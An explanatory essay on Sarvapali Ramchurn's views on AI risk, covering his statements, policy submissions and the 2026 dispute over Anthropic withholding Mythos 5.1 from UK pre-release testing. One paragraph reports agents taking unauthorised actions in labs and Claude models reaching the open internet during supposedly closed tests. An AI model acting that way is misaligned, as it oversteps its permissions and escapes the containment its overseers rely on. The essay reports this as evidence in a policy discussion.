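Ramchurn has made a few statements of his own about AI risk and signed a larger number of documents with other researchers. The joint documents are more detailed, but they are weaker evidence of his views, because someone who signs a text with 24 other people may care strongly about one part of it and merely accept the rest.

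### Statements of his own

In his 2023 interview with Connected Places Catapult, Ramchurn said he expected AI to cut costs and improve efficiency, but he worried about who would benefit. He said AI's development over the previous decade had given some companies the power "to exploit, rather than serve, society", and that rushing to make money from it would serve the richest people first. He also mentioned lost jobs, new cyber security problems and the privacy people give up when they share their data. He wanted a long-term view of AI and did not want it left "in the hands of Silicon Valley".

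He was more reassuring in August 2023. The University of Southampton's press release about Responsible AI UK, *Southampton at heart of UK’s plans to become AI powerhouse* (2023), quotes him as saying that artificial intelligence "does not need to be feared". He said it could work in a trustworthy way, but the public did not yet trust it, perhaps because it used personal data in ways people would not want. Patients would have good reason to object, for example, if a hospital program read scans accurately but its maker kept the scans to train other products. Ramchurn concluded that AI had to be technically safe and also benefit everyone, so better engineering would solve only part of the problem.

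In August 2023 most people knew the new AI systems as chatbots that answered questions, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that could carry out long tasks on a computer. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory in August 2026. Anthropic then published a review of four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. These are failures in how the systems function, which Ramchurn had sounded more confident about. They don't prove him wrong, because he said only that AI can be trustworthy, but his reassurance applies much better to an automatic train than to these agents.

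In April 2024, Ramchurn gave a talk to technologists at Bletchley Park. His slides, *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI* (2024), listed several reasons for them to care about responsible AI. AI could create new cyber vulnerabilities and leave people managing more complex systems, with one or more agents in them. It could make safety-critical systems less resilient by processing data too fast for anyone to follow. It could also fail without explanation or any means of recourse. For example, a shopper whom a face recognition system wrongly identifies as a thief may never learn why it chose her or how to complain. Pictures beside the list showed facial recognition, predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who may commit it), self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots.

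Later findings support these concerns. More than two years on, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that gaps in British regulation would leave some people harmed by AI with no redress. The committee also heard about systems that scan people's faces in public without their consent.

The slides contain only a brief comment on generative AI, which is that it had posed "significant (though not unique) challenges" to the creative industries. Ramchurn was speaking as chief executive of Responsible AI UK, so some of the wording may be the programme's.

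### Joint papers and submissions

Ramchurn, Sebastian Stein and Nicholas Jennings published "Trustworthy human-AI partnerships" in 2021, before chatbots became widely popular. They called for research into what would help people and organisations trust the machines they work with, including whole teams of robots or software agents. They thought people and industry would be slow to adopt AI without that trust. They also wanted researchers to identify the risks of these partnerships and find ways to reduce them. Some risks come from many people and machines interacting and may not be visible in any one of them, as when electric cars together overload a cable.

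Much of his joint work since then has been for governments and international bodies. Responsible AI UK's *Reports* lists six responses to official consultations and inquiries that Ramchurn co-authored. His name comes first on two, about copyright and the AI Growth Lab.

In 2024 Ramchurn and 24 others co-wrote *Responsible AI Governance*, a response to the United Nations' interim report on governing AI. *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) recommended adding legally binding rules to voluntary ones, because companies that regulate themselves can choose cheap options with little accountability. It gave the example of the Post Office scandal, in which faulty software called Horizon led to the wrongful conviction of more than 900 people who ran local post offices. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, but the scandal shows what can happen when courts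 believe a computer and the accused cannot challenge it.

They also wanted the UN to emphasise AI's environmental impact more. They suggested that companies report this impact openly, and that governments consider where the electricity comes from and what happens to old hardware. The response drew on only 13 survey replies and a video call with 20 people.

In September 2025 Ramchurn co-wrote evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights with seven others. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommended liability rules that cover an AI system from its design to its later updates. They argued that one party is rarely the sole cause of harm. For example, if a machine fails after a software update, the developer may look responsible even though the user's own settings triggered the failure. Kiden and colleagues hoped that automated reasoning tools would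 help resolve such cases, an idea similar to the record of decisions Ramchurn planned in his AXA project.

They also warned about the government's plan to use facial analysis to estimate the ages of asylum seekers who say they are under 18. Trauma and malnutrition can make children look older, so the software might classify some of them as adults.

The committee shared their concern about redress when it reported in September 2026, but it was harder on developers. It found that large technology companies could too easily pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, and it called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee's approach is probably a better starting point for someone who has suffered harm, because she is unlikely to have the time and expertise to trace the exact cause of a failure. Sarah Kiden, the lead author, also gave evidence in person. But the committee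 received more than 70 written submissions, so it is hard to tell how much difference this one made.

In January 2026, Responsible AI UK responded to *AI Growth Lab* (2025), in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a lab to trial, under relaxed rules, AI products and services "that current regulation hinders". The response (Responsible AI UK, 2026) recommended that the trials never suspend laws protecting human rights, equality, workers, consumers, personal data, the environment or intellectual property. The government had already proposed to protect several of these areas, so the response mainly added environmental, data protection and financial crime rules.

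Part of the reasoning is that some harm cannot be undone. A company can refund a customer who bought the wrong thing on an AI's advice, but it cannot make leaked medical records private again. Responsible AI UK therefore wanted safety standards to remain fully in force wherever irreversible harm was possible, for example in robotics.

It also argued that some of the barriers companies face are misunderstandings. For instance, UK data protection law does not cover truly anonymous data, but organisations often refuse to share such data as if it did. Explaining the law would remove that barrier without suspending any rules. Responsible AI UK was more willing to relax rules that require a person to do a task, if AI could do it at least as well and someone supervised the trial.

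The response combined the views of researchers across the programme, who disagreed about whether the lab would help companies. It asked the government to let university start-ups take part, and acknowledged that companies from Responsible AI UK's own schemes could benefit.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there backed a shared review of the science, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. All three list Ramchurn as a senior adviser. They cover general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, such as writing, coding and making images. They assess the evidence but do not recommend policies.

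According to Responsible AI UK, Ramchurn's focus was sustainability. The environment section of the January 2025 edition attributes about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions to data centres and data transmission, and estimates that AI used 10–28% of data centres' energy capacity. If AI's share of the emissions was similar, it produced less than 0.3% of the world total. The bigger concern was growth, since some forecasts had AI's energy demand at least doubling by 2026. More efficient chips and models had not stopped the rise, partly because cheaper computing encourages people to use more.

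The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. It no longer has separate sections on the environment, bias, privacy or copyright. The report has thus moved away from several of the subjects in Ramchurn's joint submissions, although he remained an adviser.

Ramchurn's role does not mean that he agrees with everything in the report. The chair has final responsibility for the text, and the 2025 edition includes a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of any particular writer or adviser. The advisers are unlikely to agree on everything, since they have included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. The published editions do not show which passages Ramchurn influenced. His listing shows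 that the organisers valued his expertise and that he was willing to put his name to the project.

### The dispute over testing Anthropic's models

Ramchurn contributed to a post about frontier AI on Responsible AI UK's website, dated 11 September 2026. The post lists Aled Lloyd Owen as lead author and Gina Neff and Wendy Hall as the other contributors. Its title says that Anthropic's refusal to cooperate with AISI "heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration" on assessing frontier models. The byline does not show which parts are Ramchurn's or whether he agreed with the title.

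The dispute began after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations did get access. It was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW noted that Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

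Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and that OpenAI might also withhold models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Ramchurn and his co-authors had used much the same reasoning in their UN response, where they said that voluntary rules were not enough.

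But a British law might not fix the problem. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, cutting off foreign users. A company could also avoid a British testing requirement by not releasing its model in Britain. If testing happened only in the United States, the public might learn little about it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework.

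In an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said on 3 December that AISI still had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tested the most capable models before deployment. If so, the phrase "end of the road" was premature. But he did not name any models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has started submitting its own models again.

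### Frontier risk and present harms

Ramchurn's 2024 slides give the clearest sign of his priorities. He noted that the government had recently highlighted longer-term safety issues, while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". This criticizes the neglect of nearer-term risks without implying that longer-term risks are small. In the 2025 human rights evidence, Kiden and colleagues made a similar point about AISI. They called support for the institute a step in the right direction, but thought its focus on misuse left out bias and fairness. A model could pass AISI's tests and still violate people's rights if a company or public body used it badly.

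Neither the statements by Ramchurn quoted above nor any of the three submissions includes a view on whether AI could cause human extinction or whether companies should pause its development. In December 2025, Responsible AI UK published a post by Ananya Karanam of University College London about a survey that, according to Karanam, suggested AI researchers were not concerned about an existential threat. Because Karanam wrote the post, it is not evidence of Ramchurn's opinion.

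People who would put present harms first can point to the victims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Governments can measure these harms and check whether a remedy works, for example by counting how many wrongly flagged workers win an appeal, which they cannot do for a catastrophe that has never happened. A government that cannot hold a company accountable for an unfair dismissal is also unlikely to control that company's most powerful model. Dealing with present harms builds what a government would need in a larger crisis, such as inspectors who understand AI and laws that make companies explain their failures.

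People who prioritise frontier risk reply that redress is useless if nobody survives to receive it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This is one expert's judgement, and nobody can check it as they could a face recognition system's error rate. But the argument does not depend on accepting his figure, because even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths.

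Waiting for clearer evidence is also dangerous if AI improves faster than governments can act. In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure international guardrails against losing control of AI, though he thinks it will need the support of the United States and China.

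In its Growth Lab response, Responsible AI UK wanted full safety standards wherever harm might be irreversible. That principle supports this side of the argument, since extinction is irreversible. But the response was about trials of products such as robots, so it would be a stretch to read a position on extinction into it.

Governments can often work on both kinds of risk at once. The regulator that the committee proposed could handle unfair decisions while AISI tests frontier models, although the two would compete for money and skilled staff. The conflict over access to models is harder to resolve. Kiden, Stahl and colleagues wanted companies to open their models to outside auditors, which would make bias easier to find. But if a model can break into computer networks, wider access could help criminals. Giving access only to vetted auditors would reduce that danger, but companies would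 have to agree to it or the law would have to compel them.
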